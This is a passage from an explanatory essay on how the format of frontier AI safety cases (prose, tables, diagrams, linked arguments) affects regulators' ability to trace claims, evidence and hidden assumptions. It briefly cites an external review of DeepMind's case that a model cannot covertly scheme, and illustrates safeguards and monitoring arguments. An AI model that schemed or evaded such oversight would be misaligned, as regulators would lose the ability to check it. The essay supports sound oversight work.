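# How the format of an AI safety case affects a regulator's ability to check it

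## What is an AI safety case, and who checks it?

An AI safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system's developer normally writes it, and other people decide whether to rely on it. Engineers in nuclear power, defence and rail have written safety cases for decades. The idea reached frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. A developer can give a regulator the same reasoning and test results as a long report, a table, a diagram or a data file. There is little direct evidence on how the choice of format affects AI regulators, and most of what is known about checking safety cases comes from the older industries.

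A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British military standard. As *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports it, a safety case is meant to justify calling a system acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. This does not require zero risk. Because the case is specific, one written for a chatbot behind a company login does not cover the same model once anyone can download it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that neither a folder of test results nor a checklist of good practice counts as a safety case. In its account, the developer has to explain why the results are enough, and readers should presume the system unsafe until that explanation convinces them. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, a wider class that also covers properties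 such as security or reliability.

### The parts of a case

A small example from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a manual from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), shows the parts of an argument. A vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, so the driver is breaking the speed limit. The conclusion about the driver is the *claim*. The speed, which we can suppose comes from a radar reading, is the *evidence*. A *warrant* is the stated reason why the evidence justifies the claim. In Britain, that would be the rule that no public road allows more than 70 mph. An *assumption* is something the author takes as true without supporting it, in this case that the road is public. If the road is private, the claim is no longer supported, even though the radar reading and the rule are still correct. A specific doubt that could undermine the claim in this way is a *defeater*. The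 claim has a *dependency* on the evidence, the warrant and the assumption, because it is supported only if all three hold.

The word "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work on everyday reasoning shaped the field. A warrant need not be a universal law. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* explains that when a warrant holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier such as "presumably". Safety arguments nearly always rely on warrants of this kind, which is one reason checking them takes judgement.

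In a safety case for an AI system, the same parts are bigger and harder to define. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative sketch whose top claim is that a widely available model does not pose unacceptable risk, which they define as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Supporting claims state that the model stays short of certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes evaluation results, a report by external testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and a consultation with experts on where to set the danger thresholds. The sketch also includes a safety margin for improvements after release, covering a year of better prompting and tooling plus some further training. If improvements exceed that margin, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not present the sketch as a sound case, and none of the listed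 evidence measures a probability anywhere near one in ten million. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the warrant that connects "the model failed these tests" to "the risk is below this number", which a developer could easily leave unwritten.

### From nuclear licensing to frontier AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to Habli and colleagues. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* recounts that the fire had already led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then consolidated the earlier law. A guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lists licence conditions that still oblige a site operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other British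 industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. The spread reflected a change in how regulators worked. They set the safety goal and let the operator choose the means, and the operator then had to argue that the means were good enough. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, gives an earlier origin than 1965. It traces the practice to the 1950s and its conceptual basis to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard made an explicit, structured argument the core of the document.

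In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed using the method for advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. They sorted the available arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted to behave, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. Buhl, Sett and their co-authors published their paper later that year. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies.

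Both 2024 papers relied on the record of safety cases in other industries. Many practitioners there like safety cases, but Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence of their benefits. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI researchers borrowed the name and dropped much of the method. In the older practice, engineers start the case during design and maintain it until the system retires. Much of the AI work concentrates on a justification at the point of deployment, although Buhl and her co-authors do recommend a living document. A regulator checking a maintained case receives it in successive versions and needs to see which claims are affected by a change to the model.

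### Who reads a case, and what each reader decides

Usually the developer produces the safety case, somebody reviews it, and somebody makes a decision based on it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

The developer's own board or senior management is the first to decide whether to train, release or hold back a system. They will seldom read test logs, so they need the case to state the conditions on which its conclusion depends and the events that should make them reopen it. Writing for the AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues judged in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that safety cases were, for the moment, most useful in these internal decisions. They have a red team, a group that attacks the argument, review the case before it reaches the decision-maker.

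An outside reviewer judges whether the safety case's argument holds, mostly by looking for flaws in it, but does not approve the model's release. To do this, the reviewer needs to know what the case is for, which is not always clear. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models could not covertly cause severe harm. They could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

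THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety?* explains that in licensed industries, the regulator either grants a licence to operate or asks for further assessment or more risk reduction. Buhl, Sett and their co-authors also see weaker roles for an AI regulator. It could collect safety cases for information, with no power to block a release, or consult one after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent. These roles require very different amounts of checking. A licensing authority has to work through the case before the system runs, while a body that only collects cases can review a sample, and an investigator works backwards from a known failure.

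Members of the public and businesses that build on a model decide whether to use it and whether to trust the other readers. They often have the least to go on, since a case may be long, technical and partly confidential. The Alan Turing Institute, which runs a platform for building assurance cases, accepts that the simpler cases made there are less expressive than others because it hopes more people will understand them. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), allows that a case for regulators may differ from a case for service developers for the same system. If there are two versions, somebody has to confirm that they agree.

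### The formats

That standard specifies the parts of an assurance case but requires no diagram or particular layout. AI researchers have not settled on a format either. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute list the choice of notation for frontier AI among their open problems. Six formats are worth comparing. Suppose that Claim 2, "the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided", rests on the results of Test 4 and on Assumption 1, "the testers drew out the model's full ability".

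| Format | What the regulator receives | Where the dependency appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | A report in chapters, such as a developer's risk report | In a sentence that connects the claim to the test; the assumption may be in the next line or in another chapter |
| Linked argument | Written text in which every claim has an identifier | In links from Claim 2 to Test 4 and Assumption 1, with the warrant written beside them |
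| Table | Rows of claims, with columns for evidence and assumptions | Across the row for Claim 2 |
| Diagram | Connected shapes, in a notation such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) | In the lines that join Claim 2 to the test and the assumption |
| Slide sequence | Headlines, bullet points and charts, often with a speaker | On a shared slide, or only in what the speaker says aloud |
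| Machine-readable file | Structured data that software can search | In a record for Claim 2 that holds the identifiers of Test 4 and Assumption 1 |

Real documents mix these formats. Clymer and colleagues summarise a safety case in a GSN diagram and explain the reasoning in prose. In the sketch with the one-in-ten-million threshold, the argument is a diagram while the scope, objectives and evidence are in a table, so a reader has to go back and forth between them to connect a claim to its evidence. For a large case, the standard describes an assurance case report, which gives the top claim and a complete index from which a reader can assemble the rest. A regulator who receives only that report still has to collect most of the evidence.

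### Reviewability

*Reviewability* is how readily and reliably a qualified outsider can find, follow and test the dependencies in a case. Finding a dependency means locating everything a claim rests on, including assumptions. Following it means tracing the connection and reading the warrant, and testing it means asking what happens to the claim if one of those items fails. "Readily" refers to the hours this takes, and "reliably" means that two competent reviewers working separately should find much the same dependencies and gaps. The definition specifies an outsider because authors are poor judges of their own clarity. SCSC, drawing on engineers who review assurance cases for a living, warned before frontier AI cases existed that authors assume too much knowledge in the reader and skip steps that seem obvious to them. Reviewers then have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument,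 and go through rounds of comments on presentation before they reach the substance.

A reviewable case can still be false. The GSN manual states that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that it is true. The international standard distinguishes a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are, from a sound one, which is valid and has only true premises. Reviewability concerns how easily someone can find out whether a case is valid and whether it is sound.

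Persuasion is harder to separate out because the definitions call for it: the GSN manual calls for an assurance case to be "compelling", and the standard calls for it to be "convincing". But a polished document may persuade because its weakest assumption is hard to see, and one that states the assumption on the first page may well leave its reader less confident. Safety engineers have long worried about cases that reassure without informing. The inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become a paper exercise.

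A regulator also needs access to the evidence behind a safety case. Barrett and colleagues found DeepMind's argument clearly presented, but they had no access to any underlying hazard analysis or risk assessment, if such documents existed. When a safety case links to a file that the regulator cannot open, the regulator can see that the argument depends on the file but cannot check it, and no choice of format will fix that. Even full access doesn't guarantee that a regulator can review the case, because an inspector with every log on the developer's servers may still be unable to tell which of them matter to Claim 2.

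A safety case can be easy to review and still be wrong. For example, a developer might file a one-page case claiming that a model cannot help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, citing as evidence that it failed all forty test tasks. The warrant is that a model that fails these tasks cannot give useful help, and the assumption is that the testers elicited its full abilities. A reviewer could follow the argument in ten minutes. But the testers ran the model without a search tool or extra training, and with both it passes thirty of the forty tasks. The DeepMind case is a real but milder example. One of its premises was that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers countered with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Their counterexample does not show that the model was dangerous, but it does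 show that the top claim had less support than it seemed to.

Another developer might have thorough tests, true assumptions and a conclusion that follows, but present them in a 300-page case. The harm threshold is in a separate policy document, the reason the tests are relevant appears in an appendix under a different name, and two chapters refer to the same evaluation by different titles. The reviewer has everything needed to check the case, but even a competent one might spend weeks putting it together, or give up. A regulator short of time could reasonably send this sound case back and approve the one-page case. The one-page case does have one advantage, which is that its false assumption is written down where the regulator can ask about it.

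## What must a reviewer check between a claim and its evidence?

A reader of that 300-page case might be unable to work out what the argument is, and one established review procedure starts with that task. Tim Kelly, who taught safety-critical systems at the University of York, published the procedure in 2007, and SCSC reprints it in the GSN manual. Its four steps are to understand the argument, check that it is well formed, check that it is fully expressed, and then criticise it and try to defeat it. Kelly wrote it for engineering cases in general. It is practitioners' guidance rather than the result of an experiment, and the AI examples below are invented to show how it would apply to AI.

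### The four steps

In the first step, comprehension, the reviewer finds the main claims, evidence, assumptions and context, and works out how the author connects them. For the earlier Claim 2, that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, this means finding Test 4 and Assumption 1 without yet judging either. This step takes minutes in a short case. But *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a study in which language models applied review criteria of this kind, notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

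In the second step, the reviewer checks the structure of the argument, which requires no knowledge of cyberattacks. The reviewer looks for unsupported claims, evidence with no clear purpose, fragments unconnected to the rest of the argument, and premises that depend on the conclusion they are meant to support.

An argument can pass that check and still leave out its reasoning, so in the third step the reviewer checks whether the author has explained enough. SCSC gives the example of a factory press. The claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate, and the statement directly beneath it is that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The two statements are connected, but a reader can't see how a cage makes the whole press safe. The author can fix this by adding the missing stages, in which the argument covers every identified operating hazard, including the hazard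 that the drive machinery traps the operator's hands. In an AI safety case, the equivalent would be Claim 2 with only "see Test 4" under it. A reviewer who finds this asks the developer for the warrant before continuing.

The reviewer judges the quality of the argument only in the fourth step. SCSC lists several possible weaknesses. The evidence may cover only part of the claim, as when a developer tests phishing and draws a conclusion about all cyberattacks. It may be indirect, as when it shows that staff followed the testing policy but not how the model behaves. It may concern an earlier version of the software. The claim itself may be too narrow to be useful, such as one that covers a system's safety on only one day of the week. A model that scores just under a danger threshold also gives less assurance than one that scores far below it. Two lines of evidence may rely on the same flawed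 model of the system, which makes their combined support weaker than it seems.

The reviewer also looks for defeaters that the developer has not mentioned. A *rebuttal* is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a report from an outside team that got the model to complete an attack. An *undercutting* argument is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if accurate, supports the claim. One example is that the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes. Finding unmentioned defeaters is the hardest part of the review because the reviewer has to know about things that are not in the document. Some undercutting argument is always possible in theory, and SCSC advises reviewers to use judgement about how far to pursue them.

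The order of the steps matters because an omission at an early step produces a false finding at a later one. A reviewer must know what the claims are before searching for circular reasoning, and must find a link before asking whether the author has explained it. A reviewer who starts criticising while a warrant is missing has to guess it, and may then refute an argument the developer never made. SCSC similarly warns that an argument can look weak in the fourth step only because its author expressed it badly, which is a fault that belongs to the third step.

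The later steps are also harder and need more knowledge of the subject, so it makes sense for a regulator to stop and return the case when an early step fails. This saves its experts' time, but the regulator does not learn whether the model is safe.

SCSC counts "four steps, at least", then describes a fifth, an audit of the evidence. The reviewer opens the items the case cites, confirms that they exist, and checks that they match how the author uses them. If a developer writes that the model failed all forty tasks in Test 4, the log should show forty tasks, forty failures and the right model. The reviewer also considers who produced the evidence, whether anyone competent reviewed it, and how many mistakes have turned up in it so far.

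### What a claim can depend on

In the first two steps, the reviewer mostly looks for dependencies. The obvious kind is a test that supports a claim, but an AI safety case has at least five other kinds.

| Kind of dependency | Example from an AI case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Claim 2 rests on Test 4 | The test covers only some kinds of attack |
| Definition | Claim 2 depends on the meaning of "serious", which is in a separate policy document | A new edition of the policy changes the threshold |
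| Context | Claim 2 concerns a model that people can reach only through the developer's own service | The developer later offers the model for download |
| Assumption | The testers drew out the model's full ability | Better prompting raises the score |
| Shared evidence | Test 4 also supports Claim 3, that the model gives human attackers little useful help | One error in Test 4 weakens two claims |
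| Model version | Test 4 ran on an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training | Later training changes what the model can do |

Reviewers can easily miss context and assumptions. Under SCSC's rules, an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it, and the author need not repeat it. A specialist who receives only the chapter on Claim 2 may therefore never see an assumption about the whole case that the developer stated only on the first page.

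Assumptions also raise a logical problem. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) argues that they differ little from other supporting claims, since a claim needs all of its supports to be true. But other statements may make no sense without them, just as "x divided by y is greater than 3" makes no sense if y is zero. One solution would be to read each supporting claim assuming that all the other supporting claims are true, but then two claims can each depend on the other. For example, a developer might argue that the safeguards stop misuse, assuming that nobody can remove them, and that nobody can remove them, assuming that they stop every attempt at misuse. Rushby's compromise is to let each claim assume only the ones that come before it. The order of the claims is then part of the argument, so re-sorting a table of claims by date or author could make the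 argument invalid.

### Tracing the dependencies

A safety case with these dependencies forms a *directed graph*, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each claim, test, assumption, definition and statement of context is a point, and an arrow runs from each item to whatever it depends on. The graph usually isn't a tree, in which every branch stays separate, because one test can support several claims, as Rushby points out. SCSC requires that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point.

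Suppose Claim 1, "this release poses no unacceptable cyber risk", rests on Claims 2 and 3. Claims 2 and 3 both rest on Test 4 and Assumption 1, and Claim 3 also rests on Test 7. Claim 1 also has a statement of context, that people can use the model only through the developer's service.

The reviewer follows every arrow down from Claim 3 to its end, arriving at the two tests and the assumption. The reviewer also has to look above Claim 3, because the context of Claim 1 also applies to Claim 3. The tests, the assumption and the context are everything that has to hold for Claim 3 to stand.

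Tracing upward shows which claims are in doubt if an item fails. From Test 4, the reviewer follows the arrows backwards to Claims 2 and 3, and through them to Claim 1. Someone who read only the chapter on Claim 2 would have learned only that Claim 2 depends on Test 4.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid trace a problem with evidence upward through the safety case for a nuclear reactor's control system. The top claim is that the system responds within five seconds. It is supported by tests and by an analysis of the program code, which puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds. After the regulator has accepted the case, the engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The trace leads from the timing results to the claim about the slowest path through the code, then to the 2.7-second claim, and then to the top claim. The tests still support the top claim, so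 the engineers could accept a weaker argument, but Kelly and McDermid think it is probably better to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new figure were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would have to restate the 2.7-second claim, but the margin is large enough that the five-second claim would still hold.

A change of context calls more of the case into question than a change of evidence does, because it reaches every claim that inherits the context and everything those claims support. If the developer in the cyberattack example put its model online for anyone to download, the reviewer would have to reconsider all three claims, even though no test result had changed. Tracing a change this way identifies the claims it might affect, and an engineer must then decide which ones it does. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each decision that part of the case is unaffected.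 Those notes would help a regulator reviewing the revised case, since a wrong "no impact" decision leaves no other record in the document.

The graph also makes the faults from the second step easy to define. A claim lacks support if no arrow leaves it and the author has not declared it to be an assumption. Evidence is unused if no arrow reaches it. It may be harmless padding, or a test that the developer left out of the argument because it disliked the result. Reasoning is circular if the reviewer can follow the arrows from a claim and return to it. For example, a developer might claim that its monitoring catches misuse because the monitoring software is reliable, that the software is reliable because no incident has escaped it, and that no incident has escaped it because the monitoring catches misuse. The circle is obvious when the three statements are side by side, but a careful reader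 could well miss it if they were in three chapters, each with a footnote to the next.

These checks work only for arrows that somebody has recorded. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a goal structure, GSN's diagram of claims and evidence, captures only some of the real dependencies and, in particular, omits links between items of evidence. In their example, a table of component failure rates feeds into a separate calculation of how faults combine. In an AI case, the developer might use the same language model to grade the answers in Test 4 and Test 7. If that grader is too lenient or too strict, both results are wrong, but the graph contains no path between them.

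### Two legs with one hidden assumption

Missing a shared dependency can do more damage than missing an ordinary one, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a developer claims that its released model will not enable a serious cyberattack, and offers two legs of argument. One is that the model lacks the dangerous skill. The other is that the safeguards block its misuse. The top claim holds if either leg holds. (In GSN, two lines of argument under a claim are normally both required, so the author would have to state the "either" in words.)

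Kelly and McDermid recommend supporting a claim with two lines of argument, because the second can still support it if the first fails. They also warn about common-mode failure, in which one fault undermines both. Here, the developer's tests for both lines used an earlier checkpoint, so both depend on that checkpoint behaving like the released model.

The following numbers are only illustrative. If the assumption holds, each leg fails independently with probability 0.10. The assumption itself fails with probability 0.05, and for simplicity its failure always takes both legs down. This gives three results:

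- One particular leg fails: 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 0.145
- Both legs fail, according to a reader who misses the shared assumption: 0.145 × 0.145 = 0.021
- Both legs fail, once the shared assumption is counted: 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0595

The reader who missed the assumption has the correct failure rate for each leg but wrongly multiplies the two rates, which is valid only if the legs fail independently. The top claim is nearly three times as likely to fail as this reader thinks.

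The assumption accounts for 0.05 of the 0.0595 total, or 84%, so a regulator should direct more of its questions there. If the developer halved each leg's own failure rate to 0.05, the total would fall only to about 0.052. If it halved the chance that the assumption fails, the total would fall to about 0.035. Adding a third leg with the same failure rate, tested on the same checkpoint, would lower the total only to 0.051, though a reader who multiplied the legs' overall failure rates would get 0.003. It would be more useful to ask for a sample of both sets of tests to be rerun on the released model.

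A competent reviewer could easily miss this. The chapter on skills might refer to "the March checkpoint" and the chapter on safeguards to "the pre-release model". Each leg looks complete when the reviewer traces it alone. The problem appears only if someone notices that the two names refer to the same thing, adds the assumption to the graph as a point, and traces upward from it along both legs to the top.

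The example also shows a limit of reviewing a case piece by piece. Rushby recommends this approach because large cases are too big for anyone to understand as a whole. For it to work, he wants every step from supporting claims to a higher claim to be *deductive*, meaning that the higher claim must be true if the supporting ones are. He accepts that steps from evidence to a claim cannot meet that standard, and that deductive cases may be very hard to write. The top step of the two-leg case meets the standard, because the claim follows if either leg is true. A reviewer who checked only the individual steps would pass the case without learning how likely the two legs are to fail together, because no single step shows this.

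### Calculating confidence in the whole case

Researchers have proposed many methods for calculating confidence in a safety case's top claim by scoring each item of evidence and combining the scores up the graph. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods for NASA, looking for examples in which each gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the twelve. For two of the other three, they had no worked example to reproduce, and the third method's example was not suited to this test.

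Graydon and Holloway took a case with 21 hazards and supposed that the evidence about one of them was strongly unfavourable. The method's score for the claim that all hazards were under control fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the case still counted as acceptable, because the favourable evidence on the other hazards hid the bad result. They then relabelled nineteen of the hazards as a single hazard, and the score fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed. The categories in an AI safety case look at least as arbitrary, since a developer can treat "cyberattack skills" as one item or divide it into twenty.

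Another method gave about 90% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut the analyst's confidence in the list to 0.1%, the method still gave 86%. It is unreasonable to be that confident in the system with almost no confidence in the list of hazards.

Graydon and Holloway allow that a method with some bad results might do well in most cases, but they found that no proposer had shown this with strong evidence. They therefore argue that nobody should yet use these methods to decide whether a critical system goes into service. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong. The finding covers methods published by 2016, and none of the examples involved an AI developer's safety case.

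Rushby is more optimistic about probability, but he also sees a limit to it. When supporting claims only suggest a conclusion, some condition that would make it certain must be missing. If the author knew the condition, it would belong in the argument. Since the author doesn't know it, Rushby argues, nobody can estimate the size of the gap between the claims and the conclusion. This is a serious problem for a case like the one-in-ten-million sketch, where nearly the whole argument depends on a single step of this kind.

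The two-leg calculation is open to the same criticism, because its inputs are invented and a real regulator would struggle to find better ones. But whatever the inputs, if every leg fails when a shared assumption is false, the whole case can't be more reliable than that assumption. A reviewer can apply this limit without any numbers, provided they can find the assumption in the document.

### Checks that any format must make possible

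Whether a developer files prose, a diagram or a data file, a reviewer needs to be able to:

- find the top claim and every claim below it, under names that stay the same throughout;
- go from any claim to everything it rests on, including definitions, context and assumptions stated higher up;
- go from any test or assumption to every claim that its failure would put in doubt;
- spot claims without support, evidence without a use, and circular reasoning;
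- read the warrant for each step, and see whether the claim needs all of its supports or only one;
- see which version of the model each test used, and how it differs from the released one;
- open the evidence and compare it with the developer's description;
- attach a specific doubt to the claim, test or step that it concerns.

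## How well does written prose show what depends on what?

A developer can meet every item on that list in ordinary prose, but it is also easy to miss most of them without noticing. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers in industry typically write assurance cases as free text, although researchers prefer GSN diagrams. Free text requires no training in a notation, and writers can organise it as they like. Anthropic's risk reports are also prose.

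Prose is good at expressing reasons and qualifications. Suppose a developer writes: "The model failed all forty tasks, although the testers had only two weeks, and a better-funded team would probably get further, if not as far as our threshold." That sentence gives a result, a limitation, a forecast and a degree of confidence in the forecast. A table or diagram would need four or five separate entries for the same content, and the "probably" might well get lost. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations* (2008), points out that lawyers and philosophers, whose work is largely argument, write almost entirely in prose and have never adopted diagrams. He adds that the clearest safety case in one of his earlier studies was written in prose.

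### How prose hides a dependency

Prose lets an author leave the structure of an argument vague. For example, an author who writes "The model failed the hacking tests and the safeguards blocked every attempt at misuse, so the risk is low" may mean that either finding is enough, or that the conclusion needs both. A regulator who later learns that the hacking tests were flawed can't tell whether the conclusion still stands. Other connecting words are also ambiguous. "Since" can mean "because" or only "after", and "with" can introduce a reason or a passing detail.

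Writers also like to vary their wording, which is risky when a claim has to stay the same for 300 pages. Holloway's prose version of a short safety argument first claims that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". A paragraph later, this has become "identified or sufficiently mitigated", which is true of any identified hazard, however dangerous. This is surely a slip, but it shows that even a specialist in safety arguments can accidentally change a claim in a text of under 300 words.

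Assumptions are hard to spot because nothing in a prose report marks them. A sentence such as "Later training concerned only tone and formatting" looks like background, even if two chapters of test results depend on it. References can be hard to follow, since "See the evaluation report" may leave the reviewer searching eighty pages for one figure. Sivakumar and colleagues note that cross-references interrupt the reader, and that relevant information is hard to find in a large free-text case. This is their assessment of the field rather than a measurement, and it mainly concerns systems such as drones and self-driving cars.

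Holloway replies to such criticism that authors can write prose that obscures their argument, although they don't have to. That is true, but a regulator also has to read the safety cases in which the argument is obscured.

### Five ways to write the same argument

Holloway took a small GSN diagram about an industrial control system and rewrote it in five text notations. The argument is that the system is acceptably safe because the engineers have dealt with three hazards (H1, H2 and H3) and developed the software with enough rigour. H2 is catastrophic, and the evidence about it comes from *fault tree analysis*, a way of calculating how component failures combine to cause an accident. The table shows how the claim about H2 appears in each of the five versions.

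| Notation | How the claim about H2 appears | What the notation makes explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prose | H2 is under control because the analysis puts it below one in a million per year, the limit for a catastrophic hazard | Only what the author chooses to spell out |
| Structured prose | Similar sentences, with the analysis labelled as evidence and the limit as the justification for using it | The role of each statement |
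| Outline | Claim 1.1.2, with its own numbered justification and evidence, indented under Claim 1.1 | Which claim each item belongs to |
| Mathematical proof | Numbered statements on the left and reasons on the right; "H2 has been mitigated" cites lines 2 and 3 | Which earlier lines each step uses |
| LISP style, after a programming language built from nested brackets | Short names, with the evidence and justification inside the brackets of the claim | How much of the argument each piece of context covers |

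Of the five versions, only the proof has a separate line, with a reason, for the premise that these hazards require integrity level (IL) 4. An integrity level is a grade of rigour in software development. The prose version only implies this premise, by stating that the engineers developed the main protection system to "the required IL 4". An AI developer could hide a premise in the same way by writing that a model "stayed below the required threshold" without arguing that the threshold is in the right place.

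The LISP version is clearest about which context applies to which part of the argument. Its brackets show that the list of hazards applies to both halves, and the limits on acceptable risk only to the half about hazards. The outline has to list the hazards twice and note that the two entries are the same. But the LISP version is nearly unreadable without a key to its short names. It also gives "FTA", for fault tree analysis, as the evidence for both H2 and H3. None of the five versions makes clear whether this is a single analysis, in which case one error in it could undermine both claims.

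Holloway did not test the five notations on readers. He expected safety engineers to settle eventually on some form of text supported by diagrams. The industry practice that Sivakumar and colleagues describe fits that prediction.

He went on to develop a stricter notation, which Holloway (2023), in *The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)*, sets out in its current form. The author writes each step with fixed phrases that introduce the conclusion, the reasoning, the premises and the definitions. Defeaters follow the word "unless". Several of the rules would help a reviewer:

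- A premise must be a statement that can be true or false. "The test results report" is not allowed, so the author has to write what the report shows.
- A defined term keeps one meaning throughout the document.
- "Required" means that the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, and "justified" means that they only support it.

One of Holloway's exercises concludes that at least twelve people have a certain property because each of three premises mentions four people. Its "unless" line gives the exception, "The same four people are referred to in all three premises". A developer who counts one test as three pieces of evidence is double counting in the same way.

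The 2023 version also drops an earlier rule that every step must include its reasoning. That makes FAN easier to write but worse for a regulator, because missing reasoning is one of the main things a reviewer has to look for. Holloway knows of at least five organisations that use FAN internally, but their work is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how well FAN serves reviewers.

### Two layouts for a whole document

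Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, describe a *monograph* layout that orders the whole document in four sections. The first gives the top claim and any context and assumptions that apply throughout. The second is an indented list of the lower claims, from the top down, each with a label. The third is the main section, which argues for those claims from the bottom up, so that readers see the support for a premise before they have to rely on it. The fourth is a glossary.

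The list is deliberately in the opposite order to the argument. Heavner and Holloway cite studies in which readers solved problems better when an outline did not match the order of the text, apparently because they had to think harder. Those studies were about learning from texts, and it isn't obvious that the extra effort would help an inspector check a 300-page case.

In the *tabular* layout, the main section is a table with three columns: the label, the conclusion, and an "Argument" column for everything else. Heavner and Holloway suggest it for readers who already know the system, because it is more compact and can leave steps for them to fill in, and they recommend the monograph for newcomers. They also like that a reader who already believes a conclusion can skip its support. This is convenient for a manager, but a regulator has to check the support, and a reviewer who fills in a missing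 step may supply a warrant that the developer never had. The "Argument" column also mixes evidence, assumptions, context and warrants, so the reader has to tell them apart by the wording.

For both layouts, Heavner and Holloway advise stating each assumption once, at the highest claim to which it applies, because repetition can affect how readers receive an argument. An assessor who reads the same statement five times may become more confident in the system than the evidence justifies.

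The advice is sensible but hard to follow. In the tabular version of their own example, the opening section includes the assumption that the engineers have identified all *software* hazards, and the row on hazards includes the assumption that they have identified all hazards. A reader can't tell whether this is one assumption or two. Stating an assumption only once also puts it far from most of the claims that depend on it, so reviewers can miss it.

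Heavner and Holloway proposed both layouts but did not test them. They outlined a study, with up to 144 variations, to compare the layouts with diagrams, and said they did not know which layout was easier to assess.

### What a linked argument adds

An author can state an assumption once and link to it wherever it matters. Linked arguments have no agreed standard. The specification below combines Holloway's labels, Heavner and Holloway's rule on assumptions, and the checks from the previous section.

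1. Every claim, assumption, definition, model version and item of evidence has an identifier that never changes. Outline numbers such as 1.1.2 are a poor choice, because a new claim in the middle renumbers the ones after it.
2. Each claim lists everything it directly rests on, and states whether it needs all of those items or only one.
3. Each step has a warrant, in ordinary sentences, with whatever qualifications it needs.
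4. A link to evidence opens the exact table or log, in the edition that the author used.
5. An index runs the other way, from each item to the claims and other entries that use it.

The example of the two legs with a hidden shared assumption shows the difference. In ordinary prose, the developer might write:

> The released model will not enable a serious cyberattack. In our capability evaluations, the March checkpoint completed none of the 40 intrusion tasks, so we believe it lacks the skills a major attack would require. We have also built safeguards that refuse harmful requests and suspend users who persist. As the safeguards report describes, an outside team made 600 attempts to misuse the pre-release model, and the safeguards stopped them all. Later training concerned tone and formatting, and we do not expect it to have changed these results materially. We therefore consider the cyber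 risk low, with the safeguards providing additional protection.

It reads well, and a busy reviewer might accept it. But the passage doesn't say whether the conclusion needs both legs. "Serious cyberattack", "major attack" and "cyber risk" may or may not mean the same thing. "These results" could refer to both sets of tests or only to the second. Nothing in it tells the reader that the March checkpoint and the pre-release model are the same model. As a linked argument, with each identifier working as a link, it might look like this:

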